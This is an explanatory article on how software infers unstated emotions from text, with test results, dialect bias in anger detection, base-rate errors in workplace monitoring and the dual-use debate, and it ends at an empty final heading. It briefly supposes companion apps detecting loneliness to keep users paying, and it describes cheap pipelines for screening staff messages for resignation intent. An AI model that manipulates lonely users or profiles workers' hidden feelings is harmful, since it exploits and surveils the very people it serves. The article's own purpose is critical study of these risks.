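# Emotion and sentiment recognition: misuse in employee monitoring, political messaging and conversational agents

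## How software infers emotions that people do not state

Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer a person's emotion from text, voice, face, behaviour or bodily signals. Sentiment analysis is coarser and classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral, either overall or towards a particular target such as a product or a politician. Venkit, Srinath and colleagues (2023) reviewed 189 papers on sentiment analysis in *The Sentiment Problem* and found that fewer than 5% tried to define sentiment. The phrase "sentiment analysis" probably goes back to a 2001 attempt to classify stocks from opinions on a message board. Researchers then applied it to product reviews and, by 2009, to feelings in tweets. EU law uses "emotion recognition" more narrowly, only for inference from biometric data, which excludes text on its own (*Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*,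 2026).

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists inputs that software can use to infer emotions, including facial expressions, gait, gestures, skin conductance, blood flow, breathing, the force of a touch, speech and writing. Some systems also use heart rate from a wristband, pupil size from a camera, or the intervals between keystrokes. A fast pulse or a wide pupil suggests that someone is worked up, but doesn't show whether the cause is anger, delight or climbing stairs. Writing usually gives more information about what happened and what the writer thinks of it.

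An employee might write in a work message, "Third weekend in a row. Happy to help, as ever." Felt emotion is what the employee feels, and perceived emotion is what a reader thinks the employee feels. These can differ from each other and from the impression the employee is trying to give. A furious employee may try to seem cheerful and convince the manager, while a colleague at the next desk notices the strain. Mohammad holds that no machine can determine a person's true emotional state. On this view, a system can at best capture what someone is trying to convey or what others perceive, and it often gets even that wrong.

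Emotion also differs from mood, attitude and intention. Jurafsky and Martin (2020), in *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, adopt a typology by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, in which an emotion is a relatively brief response to an event that the person judges to be important. A mood is weaker, lasts longer and often has no apparent cause. An attitude is an enduring like or dislike of a thing or a person, and is mostly what sentiment analysis is meant to extract. For example, resentment at a Saturday shift is an emotion, a gloomy month is a mood, and a settled dislike of the manager is an attitude. Intention is what the person means to do, either with the sentence itself (complain, tease, refuse) or afterwards. The sender may resent the request without intending to resign, so detecting resentment is not enough to establish that the sender plans to leave.

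### Emotion without emotion words

Indirect emotional meaning is emotion that a person conveys without stating it, through irony, understatement, an account of events, or context. Researchers also call it implicit emotion or implicit sentiment.

Irony expresses a feeling through words that suggest the opposite: "Another reorganisation, just what we needed." Understatement makes a feeling seem weaker than it is, as when someone whose client has just walked out reports that the meeting "could have gone better". A description of events can also convey emotion without any emotion words. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short stories of this kind for testing language models. In one, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother's signature is on the withdrawal form. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. The story contains no word for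 anger, but most readers would recognise it. Each story is paired with a neutral version that has the same people and objects. In the neutral version of this story, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother only co-signed the account.

An omission is harder to identify, because the evidence is something missing. A colleague who ends every message with "Thanks so much!" one day replies "Received." The word isn't hostile, but anyone who knows the colleague's habits will wonder whether something is wrong. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Kumar and Jaidka (2026) ran six online focus groups on how people interpret posts on X. Participants drew meaning from the absence of cues they expected, such as emphatic punctuation, and tended to read ambiguous posts negatively. That tendency is also relevant to the weekend message, since "Happy to help!" and "Happy to help, as ever." differ by two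 words and an exclamation mark.

*Surfacing the Unsaid* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies such cases by scoring both the surface of a text and its implied feeling as positive, neutral or negative. This gives nine combinations, which range from agreement to outright reversal. The weekend message, read as irony, has a positive surface and a negative implication, while affectionate teasing has a negative surface and a positive implication. The paper's 51,823 Chinese examples come from conversations, social media comments, customer service and question-and-answer pages. The paper names irony, understatement, politeness and the suppression of feeling as common sources of the mismatch.

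### One message, three methods

The oldest common method uses a word list, or lexicon, that gives each word a score. One example is VADER, a lexicon with accompanying software. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, ten people rated each candidate word from −4 to +4, and the developers kept about 7,500 entries whose ratings did not vary too much. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER's *About the Scoring* explains that the program scores a text by adding up the scores of the listed words it finds, adjusting them by a few rules and rescaling the total to between −1 and +1.

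Software that uses a list of this kind labels the weekend message "positive". "Happy" counts as positive in all three of the older lists that Jurafsky and Martin compare. If "weekend" is on a list, it is more likely to count as pleasant than unpleasant. A list with emotion categories would probably lead the software to add the label "joy".

More finely graded word scores do not solve this problem. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) rates more than 55,000 English words and phrases on valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). For an earlier version, annotators saw four words at a time and picked the highest and lowest on the quality being rated. A word's score was the share of times it was picked as highest minus the share of times it was picked as lowest. The resulting ratings are careful, but they apply to words, while the grievance in the message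 comes from a situation, a lost weekend, that the list does not include. When Keeman ran VADER on the stories without emotion words, the median score was slightly above zero for the rage stories and well below zero for the amazement stories. The program was scoring incidental words such as "died" and "approved".

To train a classifier, developers collect texts labeled with emotions, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new text, the classifier outputs a probability for each label. Modern classifiers process words in combination, so "happy" next to "as ever" can count differently from "happy" alone.

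The classifier's label for the weekend message therefore depends on its training examples. It will likely choose joy or neutral if they included thousands of customer-service replies with "happy to help" under those labels, but it may give annoyance the highest probability if they included plenty of sour office chat. Either way, the classifier relies on resemblance to past examples and has no explicit step for working out that somebody has lost a weekend. Resemblance can be enough to detect that something is wrong without identifying what. For example, a classifier that Keeman tried detected emotion in the stories but named the intended one only 5.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for texts with emotion words.

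A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, can infer an emotion from the event itself. This approach draws on appraisal theory in psychology, which holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluation, or appraisal, of an event, for example as unfair or beyond their control, so the same event can produce different emotions in people who evaluate it differently. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) turns the theory into a chain that runs from the situation to reasoning about what the person believes and wants, then to ratings of the person's appraisals, and finally to the emotion. It uses five core appraisals, which can be applied to the weekend message one at a time.

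- Relevance: weekends matter to most people, so the event is important to the sender.
- Congruence: work on a third weekend conflicts with a probable wish for rest.
- Certainty: the sender presents the pattern as a fact and not as a worry.
- Control: "as ever" hints that the sender does not feel free to refuse.
- Accountability: somebody presumably asked, so there is somebody to blame.

An unwelcome event that someone else is responsible for typically produces anger or, in a polite office, the milder emotion of resentment. If no one were to blame, the same steps would lead towards resignation or tiredness. The model can then compare the inferred resentment with the cheerful wording, treat "happy to help" as irony or good manners, and answer "resentment, politely masked". Much of this is guesswork, because the message does not mention work, a manager or a request, and the model supplies them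 from general knowledge of how such messages arise.

Language models also give different answers to the same question on different runs. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a laptop owner who writes that the only thing they miss about an old machine is its backlit keys. A model asked for the writer's sentiment towards backlit keys can reason that people miss what they liked and answer positive, or that the writer is disappointed with the present laptop and answer negative. Eight of ten attempts ended in negative and two in positive, so the common technique of taking the majority answer would have given the wrong result.

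The written-out steps may not reflect what happens inside the model. Sun and colleagues found that the models that predict emotions more accurately are not always those whose predictions shift more when the appraisal changes, and they suspect that some models rely on learned associations between situations and emotion labels. There is better evidence that models do more than spot emotion words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity on those stories, and derived a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The patterns also appeared for prompts that mostly did not name the emotion, such as one about an eviction notice after 18 months without work. In another test, the researchers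 changed only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the emotion patterns changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

### What earlier messages add

Zheng and colleagues pair every text in their collection with its surrounding discourse because, they argue, a reader often cannot infer an implied feeling from an isolated sentence. In a test item from *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), a woman remarks to her husband that he and someone else are chatting happily, and asks whether he would like her to keep out of the way. The line could pass for tact on its own, but earlier in the dialogue she found that he was deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend, and the correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

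The weekend message could also be resentful or sincere, depending on the context. If it answers a manager's request from Friday evening, and the sender had mentioned on Wednesday that their daughter's birthday was on Saturday, resentment is by far the most likely reading. If the sender volunteers at an animal shelter and wrote the day before that these Saturdays were the best part of the week, the same ten words are sincere, and perhaps a little proud.

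A word list gives the same score in both cases. A classifier can tell them apart only if its input includes the earlier messages and its training covered such threads. A language model can read the whole conversation and a description of the people in it. An organisation that holds years of someone's correspondence is therefore much better placed to infer their feelings than a stranger with a single message, even if both use the same software.

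### How training labels are made

Classifiers learn from labels, and most tests of language models score them against labels, so it matters who supplied the labels and what they were asked. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, as applied to nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers read a short text and select every emotion that applies from anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, or choose neutral. They rate each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). An emotion is included in the final label if at least two annotators rated it 1 or higher and its average rating is above 0.5.

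Suppose five annotators read the weekend message. One rates anger at 2, another at 1, and three see none. The average is (2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.6, so the label includes anger. If the first annotator had chosen 1 instead, the average would have been 0.4 and the label would not have included anger, even though two of the five annotators still noticed it. Muhammad and colleagues also publish the individual ratings, because disagreement among annotators is itself informative.

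Nobody asks the writer at any point in this procedure. Muhammad and colleagues state that their labels record "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt". *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Morozov, Mogilevskii and Shirnin, 2025) describes an entry in a research competition that had the same target and expressly set aside the speaker's true emotions. Researchers rely on strangers' labels largely for practical reasons. They gather posts in bulk from sites such as Reddit and Weibo, where they cannot reach the writers, and strangers are cheaper. Sun and colleagues, who collected both kinds of label, paid £4.20 for each first-person account with its labels and £1.68 for each observer's reading.

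Language models increasingly do the first round of labelling. Zheng and colleagues had two models label each text and kept the labels they agreed on. People settled some of the disagreements, and another model settled the rest. That model judged each case twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time, and the researchers discarded any case in which its choice changed. When three experts relabelled 300 of the human-checked texts, their agreement on the exact emotion was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is perhaps not surprising with 25 emotions to choose from and so much left unsaid, but it means that the "correct" label is often one of several defensible readings.

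Some researchers ask people about their own emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users label 729 of their own posts, and found that outside annotators, human or machine, often chose different labels. The users marked the emotions they believed their posts expressed, which may not be everything they felt. Sun and colleagues came closer to felt emotion by asking people about a recent event in their own lives, though that method also depends on memory and candour.

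A system trained on the usual labels learns to predict a typical reader's impression. If it marks the weekend message as resentful, the output means that most readers would probably take it that way, though the sender may disagree. People with power over the sender can still act on the output. An employer can scan messages, calls or video for resentment and stress that workers have chosen not to express. A political campaign can infer which voters are anxious or angry and word its appeals accordingly. *DialToM* (2026), a test of how well models predict conversations from people's mental states, lists this kind of targeting among the dangers of better inference. The maker of a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, can detect that a user is lonely and use that to keep them talking or paying.

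## How accurately indirect emotion can be recognised

Most tests of emotion recognition report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the model finds): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect answer scores 1. Suppose the sender of the weekend message felt resentful and tired, and a model outputs "resentful, sad, anxious". Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

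Recent language models recognise emotion roughly as well as a human stranger does when someone describes an emotional event at some length. They do much worse when the speaker is hiding the emotion.

### Recent test results

CAREBench, a test by Sun and colleagues, contains 1,000 accounts of real events, with emotions labelled by the people who lived through them. Five strangers read each of 500 accounts and guessed the labels, and six models did the same task. On negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the strangers. On positive emotions, the strangers scored 0.62, GPT-5.2 0.56 and Claude 0.49. The models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. These figures average the scores of individual accounts. If all the labels are pooled instead, Claude scores slightly higher than the strangers on positive emotions too, so the strangers'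 lead there depends on the scoring method.

The models were weaker at the reasoning that should lead to the emotion, especially about accountability, control and certainty. The first two distinguish resentment from resignation in the weekend message. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Claude their own written reasoning as extra input, their scores on negative emotions fell by 0.10 and 0.06 respectively. The models tended to describe the events in exaggerated emotional language, which may have made their final answers less accurate.

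People who describe an emotional event for a study have little reason to disguise what they felt. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* tests concealed emotion separately, with items that experts wrote in Chinese and English. The best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the concealed emotion correctly in only 38% of English items. GPT-5 scored 32% on concealed emotions and 60% on apparent ones in English, and 58% and 67% in Chinese.

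In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying how to improve it, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior felt aggrieved, while the experts chose aversion or dissatisfaction. The models repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for hurt. A manager might respond to those two feelings very differently.

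Implicit sentiment is easier to recognise, because the system mostly has to choose between positive, negative and neutral. Ren and colleagues propose a method for this task, CAPITAL, which is meant to improve on taking a model's most frequent answer. It draws 20 chains of reasoning from a model, groups them by similarity and picks one representative from each group. The model then revises each representative five times, using examples of similar mistakes. An answer's final score is the share of revisions that reach it, weighted by group size.

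Suppose 12 of the 20 chains end with the conclusion that the laptop owner dislikes backlit keys, and eight end with the opposite conclusion. A majority vote gives "negative". If three of the five revisions in the larger group switch to "positive", and all five in the smaller group remain "positive", then "positive" scores (12/20 × 3/5) + (8/20 × 5/5) = 0.76 and wins.

With a version of the older model LLaMA-3, CAPITAL scored 72 out of 100 on implicit sentiment in restaurant reviews and 74 in laptop reviews, 4 and 8 points better than majority voting. On all the reviews, both explicit and implicit, it scored 95 for restaurants and 87 for laptops. Implicit sentiment was therefore clearly harder to recognise, even in product reviews, where people usually want their opinion to be understood.

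Detecting emotion is much easier than naming it. Keeman ran a small classifier on stories without emotion words, and it gave them an average 44% probability of being emotional, against 24% for their neutral versions. But it labelled most of them as disgust and named the correct emotion only 5.2% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among its seven labels (14%). Keeman also wrote milder stories, closer to everyday work irritation than to fury. For these, the probability of emotion was 29%, not far above neutral. Most office messages are presumably closer to the milder stories.

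Larger models represent more information about indirect emotion internally. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six language models. The probes separated emotional from neutral stories perfectly, and at naming one of eight emotions they did only 1–7% worse than on texts with emotion words. However, models may not fully use this information in their answers. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), Iyer, Koyejo and Shani asked seven small open models to label Reddit comments. The best F1 score was 0.29 with 28 labels and 0.43 with four broad classes. The models' internal activity separated positive from negative emotion most clearly, although probes could still recover finer distinctions.

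Newer models do not necessarily understand emotions in a more human way. The 2026 version of *Too Categorical to be Human* compares eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 72 people in the United States. Both groups read everyday scenarios that named the emotion and rated them on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant the situation was. A statistical classifier predicted the emotion from a model's ratings with an F1 of 0.63 to 0.80, but from people's ratings with an F1 of only 0.26. People appraise guilt, for example, in many different ways, while a model gives roughly the same typical ratings each time. Ratings from GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash were the most uniform.

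The models also resembled one another more than groups of people did, so checking one model with another is probably less of a safeguard than asking a second person. When the researchers left out the name of the emotion, 47% of the models' answers pointed to the wrong emotion.

The companies behind these models have since released stronger ones, which may well score higher.

### What a high score shows

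A high score shows agreement with the labels, which mostly come from strangers rather than the writers. When Li and colleagues used labels that writers gave their own posts, language models from 2024 reached an F1 of 0.40. Human annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other annotators scored 0.28. Agreement was close mainly when the post was explicit, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". One writer posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and chose love, excitement and optimism, which are hard to infer from the wording alone. Others used emotional language but labelled their posts neutral.

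A research competition in 2026 came closer to measuring felt emotion. Workers in the US service industry answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ranked first overall, which used GPT-5. Its predictions correlated with the workers' own ratings at 0.67 for pleasantness and 0.55 for intensity, where 1 is perfect. Squaring the correlations suggests that the system accounted for roughly 44% and 31% of the variation.

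That is a respectable result, but the workers were answering a direct question about their feelings, and 48% of the texts were just lists of feeling words. Resentment that a worker was masking would be harder to recognise. The text added little to predictions of how a worker's feelings would change next, and the best model for this left out the text and relied on that worker's recent ratings.

A single label can also hide real ambiguity. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the example of a text that two annotators label "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". If readers in general would split 40/40/20, no single label can match more than 40% of them, however many annotators the researchers add. If most readers would say "disappointed" and these five split by chance, adding annotators would reveal the majority. Five labels are too few to distinguish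 between these possibilities.

Small panels also make texts look clearer than they are. If readers are truly split 40/40/20 among three labels, the probability that two randomly chosen readers disagree is 1 − (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.64, but the same calculation on five annotators' votes gives only 0.51 on average. A classifier trained on the winning label may answer "confused" with 95% confidence, even though most readers would say something else. Language models cannot yet make up for the missing readers. When Sun and colleagues had four open models simulate a range of observers, the models poorly reproduced which appraisals people disagreed about, with rank correlations no higher than 0.28.

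Inoshita concludes that the person who has an emotion has the final say about what it is. The statistics alone do not establish this, because they describe disagreement among readers, not what the person felt. The conclusion also depends on a moral premise, which Inoshita states openly, that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover.

### The dispute over outward signs

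Psychologists have long debated whether outward signs, mainly facial expressions, reliably reveal emotion. Paul Ekman's research on facial expressions produced the list of six basic emotions that many datasets still use. According to Inoshita's summary, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found no one-to-one correspondence between facial movements and emotions. People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but they are often angry without scowling, and they also scowl when concentrating. Barrett's wider theory is that people construct emotions from context, personal history and learned concepts, so an emotion has no fixed outward sign.

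Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues disagreed in a companion article. They argued that the failure of six stereotyped expressions to indicate emotion reliably does not show that expressions in general are unreliable. In their view, there are dozens of emotions, which blend into one another, and researchers should study faces together with voice, posture and context.

Much of Barrett's criticism also applies to text. The dove post conveys three emotions with little outward sign of them, and the "neutral" posts use emotional language without conveying emotion. People can also control their text more easily than their faces. For example, the sender of the weekend message can reread it, delete a complaint and add "Happy to help" before sending it.

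However, text can describe the event that caused an emotion. An email thread may mention the cancelled birthday party that a photograph of a scowl does not show. Both sides of the dispute consider context important, and language models can use it. The criticism is therefore strongest for a short message on its own and weaker for a full account like those in CAREBench, although even there the best scores were only a little above 0.6.

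### Uneven accuracy across languages and groups

Accuracy also depends on the writer's language. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tests emotional responses that differ between cultures, found that models did better in English and Spanish than in Chinese, Japanese and Swahili. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4 scored about 84 out of 100 on sentiment in English and about 67 in languages with little training data. On the test of concealed emotion, however, models scored higher in Chinese than in English. Researchers at Chinese universities built that test, and some of its cues may not work as well in English.

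Differences within one language can be just as large. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, compared tweets in General American English with tweets in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Only African American speakers of the dialect labelled the tweets that used it heavily. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the dialect tweets they labelled as not angry, compared with 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English. GPT-based models also wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect tweets.

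Profanity was part of the cause, because it influenced the models and annotators from outside the community more than it influenced speakers of the dialect. "You're a fool", for instance, can be friendly banter. Dorn and colleagues had only three annotators from the community, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap is large and matches a familiar stereotype of Black people as angry.

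### What the errors mean for employees

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an employer scans the messages of 1,000 employees, of whom 50 are distressed. If the detector catches 80% of the distressed employees and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 40 people who are distressed and 95 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
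| Distressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not distressed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. Employees who are not distressed outnumber the 50 who are by 19 to 1, so a small error rate in the larger group produces more flags than a high success rate in the smaller one. If 200 employees were distressed, 67% of flags would be correct. If only 10 were, 7% would be.

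A false-alarm rate of 10% may also be optimistic. SpanEmo's rate for anger in General American English was 25%, and at that rate only 14% of the flags for distress would be correct. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, several models made this kind of mistake with distress, giving a raised risk rating to a user who complained of work stress but was looking forward to a holiday.

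If the employer sees results only for groups, no individual receives a false flag. The employer can also correct the group figure if it knows the error rates. The share of employees flagged is 13.5%, nearly three times the true 5%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true share.

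The correction works well only for large groups. Chance typically moves the estimate by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction for 1,000 employees, and by about 3 points for a department of 200. For a team of ten, it moves the estimate by about 14 points, which makes the result useless. A team with no flags, for example, would get an estimate of minus 14%.

Group results do not remove bias either. Suppose a department of 200 has the same 5% of distressed employees, but many of its staff write in a dialect that raises the department's false-alarm rate to 20%. The detector flags 8 people correctly and 38 wrongly, or 23% of the department. If the employer applies the company-wide correction, it will conclude that about 19% of the department is distressed, almost four times the true figure.

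## Dual use: whether better recognition makes misuse more likely

A method, dataset or model has dual use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. EU trade rules apply the term to goods with both civilian and military applications, which covers little language technology. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora et al., 2023) therefore defines dual use in language technology as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes harm from errors, such as a classifier finding anger in friendly tweets because of the writer's dialect. It also excludes products whose main purpose is harmful, such as software sold to employers for finding disgruntled staff. More accurate recognition reduces harm from errors, but it could make deliberate misuse easier.

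A definition that requires malice can exclude harmful uses, though. A manager who looks up which employees are likely to resign and then promotes someone else may see this as ordinary planning. Those employees lose out whatever the manager's motive, so the broader definition fits such cases better.

### A burnout detector

*BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) presents a burnout detector for people who maintain open-source software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Many of them have no manager who would notice a decline, and those who have already withdrawn are the least likely to answer a questionnaire. Each month, the detector computes 14 signals of exhaustion and disengagement, including the share of activity outside a person's usual hours, the number of code changes, and how closely messages resemble phrases such as "running on empty". It compares each signal with the person's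 history and combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1.

Ten of the 68 people in the test had publicly disclosed burnout, and the detector flagged eight of them 5 to 16 months before the disclosure. It also flagged 11 of 46 people in a comparison group. At those rates, most flags would be wrong unless nearly a quarter of the people were burned out. These figures are rough because there were few cases and the researchers fitted the detector to the same people they tested it on. When they left out each disclosed case in turn, seven of the ten still scored above the 80th percentile of the comparison group.

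The detector flagged 10 of 12 people whose output had collapsed without any public mention of burnout. That result would interest an employer deciding whom to replace.

Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Exodus*, came closer still to predicting resignations. They collected 354,861 Reddit posts by people who work in cybersecurity and IT. A general-purpose language model, Kimi K2.5, labelled posts for four burnout symptoms and, in a separate pass, for an intention to leave the job or profession. The model found this intention in 2.7% of posts with no symptoms and 51.3% of posts with all four. The study did not track who actually resigned.

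Another model labelled the posts by topic, including toxic culture and management failure. An employer who applied those labels to staff messages would get something close to a list of employees likely to complain. Mehjabin and colleagues say they do not want employers to use their method on staff.

### Beneficial uses

Kintsugi, which developed mental-health software, offered a tool that analysed 20 seconds of speech during a remote medical appointment and prompted the clinician to ask further questions if it found signs of depression or anxiety. This could help with patients who say they are fine when they are not. A crisis line could use similar software on text to move messages that hint at suicide to the front of the queue, even if they contain none of the obvious words. Moderators could use it to distinguish banter from bullying, which may not involve any insults. Interfaces could describe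 a speaker's tone in captions for deaf viewers, or help autistic people who find expressions hard to read. Sedenberg and Chuang (2017) pointed out in *Smile for the Camera* that software for analysing faces could serve both autism therapy and surveillance.

Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition*, add teaching, managing chronic illness and detecting tired or angry drivers. Their list consists mostly of possible uses, with little evidence of measured benefits. It also includes monitoring employees' performance as a benefit, so even which uses are good and which are bad is open to dispute.

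### The argument for concern

In a 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of language-technology professionals considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but about 32% took no steps to prevent misuse. Only 48 people completed the survey, nearly all of them in Europe and North America.

Papers on emotion recognition often mention the risk in a sentence or two. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NTDH*, trained a small model to rate emotions in tweets. They warn that models which support mental-health screening "can also enable intrusive surveillance of individuals' emotional states". Iyer and colleagues list "profiling, surveillance, targeted persuasion, or automated decisions in sensitive settings", and advise against judging individuals by the emotion categories they studied. Neither paper explains how its own results would make such misuse more likely. A full argument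 needs four premises:

1. The same inference serves helpful and harmful ends.
2. Gains on research tests carry over to real deployments.
3. Misusers would otherwise lack the capability.
4. Greater accuracy makes the misuse more effective or more common.

### How far the helpful and harmful inferences overlap

Burnout and the wish to leave are related, but a detector for one detects the other only moderately well. Among posts with a single burnout symptom, Mehjabin and colleagues found an intention to leave in 20.8% of those that expressed exhaustion and 40.7% of those that expressed mental distance, a loss of belief that the work is worthwhile. A counsellor would want to know about both symptoms, while an employer trying to forecast resignations would mostly look for mental distance.

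The employer would do better still to look directly for an intention to leave. Of the 144,652 posts that passed a first screening, about 6,900 (4.75%) expressed this intention. About 3,600 of these showed no burnout symptom, so a burnout detector would have missed roughly half of them. The language model also labelled intentions more accurately than symptoms. On posts where two human coders agreed, its F1 score was 0.98 for an intention to leave and 0.75 across the four symptoms. Burnout detection can therefore serve both purposes, but an employer with a general-purpose model does not need it to find people who want to leave.

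### From research tests to workplaces

Emotion classifiers often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Programmers "kill" and "execute" processes, for example, and general sentiment tools count those words as negative. Sanko and colleagues cite F1 scores of 0.15 to 0.64 on positive and negative messages, even for classifiers trained on software text. When they retrained a newer classifier on labelled examples, it reached 0.89 across positive, negative and neutral messages. A large employer could label a few thousand of its own messages and probably get a similar improvement.

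Sarcasm is harder to fix. It was the main reason that Sanko and colleagues' detector wrongly matched messages to phrases about exhaustion or disengagement. Zhu and colleagues' model made the opposite mistake when it rated the tweet "The fun never stops", which carried a sarcasm hashtag, as negative. Annotators had rated it as somewhat positive. Zhu and colleagues say that any use on real people would require validation well beyond their test.

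Employees may also change how they write once they know the software is analysing their messages. Mehjabin and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of cybersecurity practitioners said they were unlikely to report work-related stress or burnout to management. People already this guarded would presumably write even more carefully. Some may have a language model write their messages, which would leave fewer traces of their own mood.

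Better emotion recognition might not improve a burnout detector much. In Sanko and colleagues' system, the signals with the largest average weights were off-hours activity (2.67) and the number of code changes (2.42). Language about exhaustion came third, at 1.32. An employer can measure the first two from ordinary logs without emotion recognition.

### What misusers can already do

The marginal contribution of a release is how much it adds to what a misuser could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a six-step assessment for open models, whose weights anyone can download:

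- Identify the threat and the people behind it.
- Establish the existing risk.
- Establish the existing defences.
- Look for evidence of added risk.
- Ask how easily new defences could counter it.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, none of them about emotion recognition, and found that six were incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

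The hard case is an employer who holds years of staff messages and wants to know who will resign or complain. That employer can already ask a general-purpose model. Mehjabin and colleagues labelled symptoms without an emotion dataset, using only written criteria they adapted from a clinical questionnaire. One more public dataset of labelled emotions therefore adds little to what the employer can already do.

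The main reply is that specialised models make large-scale use cheaper and more private. Zhu and colleagues used 16,302 training records to turn Qwen3-8B, a small open model, into an emotion specialist. Its ratings of emotional intensity correlated with the annotators' at 0.862, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4. That comparison favours the specialist because GPT-4 dates from 2023. The correlations were much closer for ratings of how positive or negative a tweet was, at 0.840 for the specialist and 0.825 for GPT-4.

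Labelled data also helps the small models that Iyer and colleagues tested. Probes trained on the models' internal activity reached F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.40 on the 28 emotions, while the models' own answers scored at most 0.29.

Even cruder tools can make surveillance cheaper. For their first screening, Mehjabin and colleagues labelled 410 posts by hand and tested a classifier based on word frequencies. On the 82 test posts, it was right 84.2% of the time and the best Kimi prompt 87.8%, a difference of only three posts. They used the cheaper classifier on the whole collection, and it passed 41% of the posts on to the language model. An employer could cut the cost of reading staff messages in the same way.

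Privacy is a weaker reason to single out specialised models, because general-purpose open models also run privately. Kapoor and colleagues explain that developers of open models cannot see what people do with them on their own computers, and cannot withdraw copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible for this reason. Compared with a general-purpose open model, a specialised one mainly lowers the cost per message.

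Hosting a model does not guarantee protection against misuse. The provider could notice an employer submitting thousands of staff messages and cut off access, but a request to find signs of burnout may look the same whether it comes from an occupational-health service or from a manager planning dismissals.

Kintsugi spent $30 million on its voice-screening technology and made its core work open source when it closed. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication helps people most when they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. An employer with recordings of staff calls and a few engineers fits that description, so Kintsugi's release probably helps such an employer more than another text dataset would.

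Researchers sometimes defend a publication on the grounds that others would soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe object that if everyone reasons this way, nobody holds back. They would have researchers ask instead what rule they want the whole field to follow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises a similar concern that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

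These objections are strongest for capabilities that are still scarce. General-purpose models already infer emotions from text, and rules about future papers can't undo their release. But researchers across the field could still prevent the release of, for example, a large collection of private work messages labelled to show which senders later resigned, if they agreed to hold back.

Publication can also help people defend themselves. A developer can usually fix a published software flaw, but people cannot simply stop showing feelings at work. They can learn from a paper like Sanko and colleagues' that late-night activity raises their score, and hide that activity, but the people who most need support may hide it too.

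### Whether accuracy increases the harm

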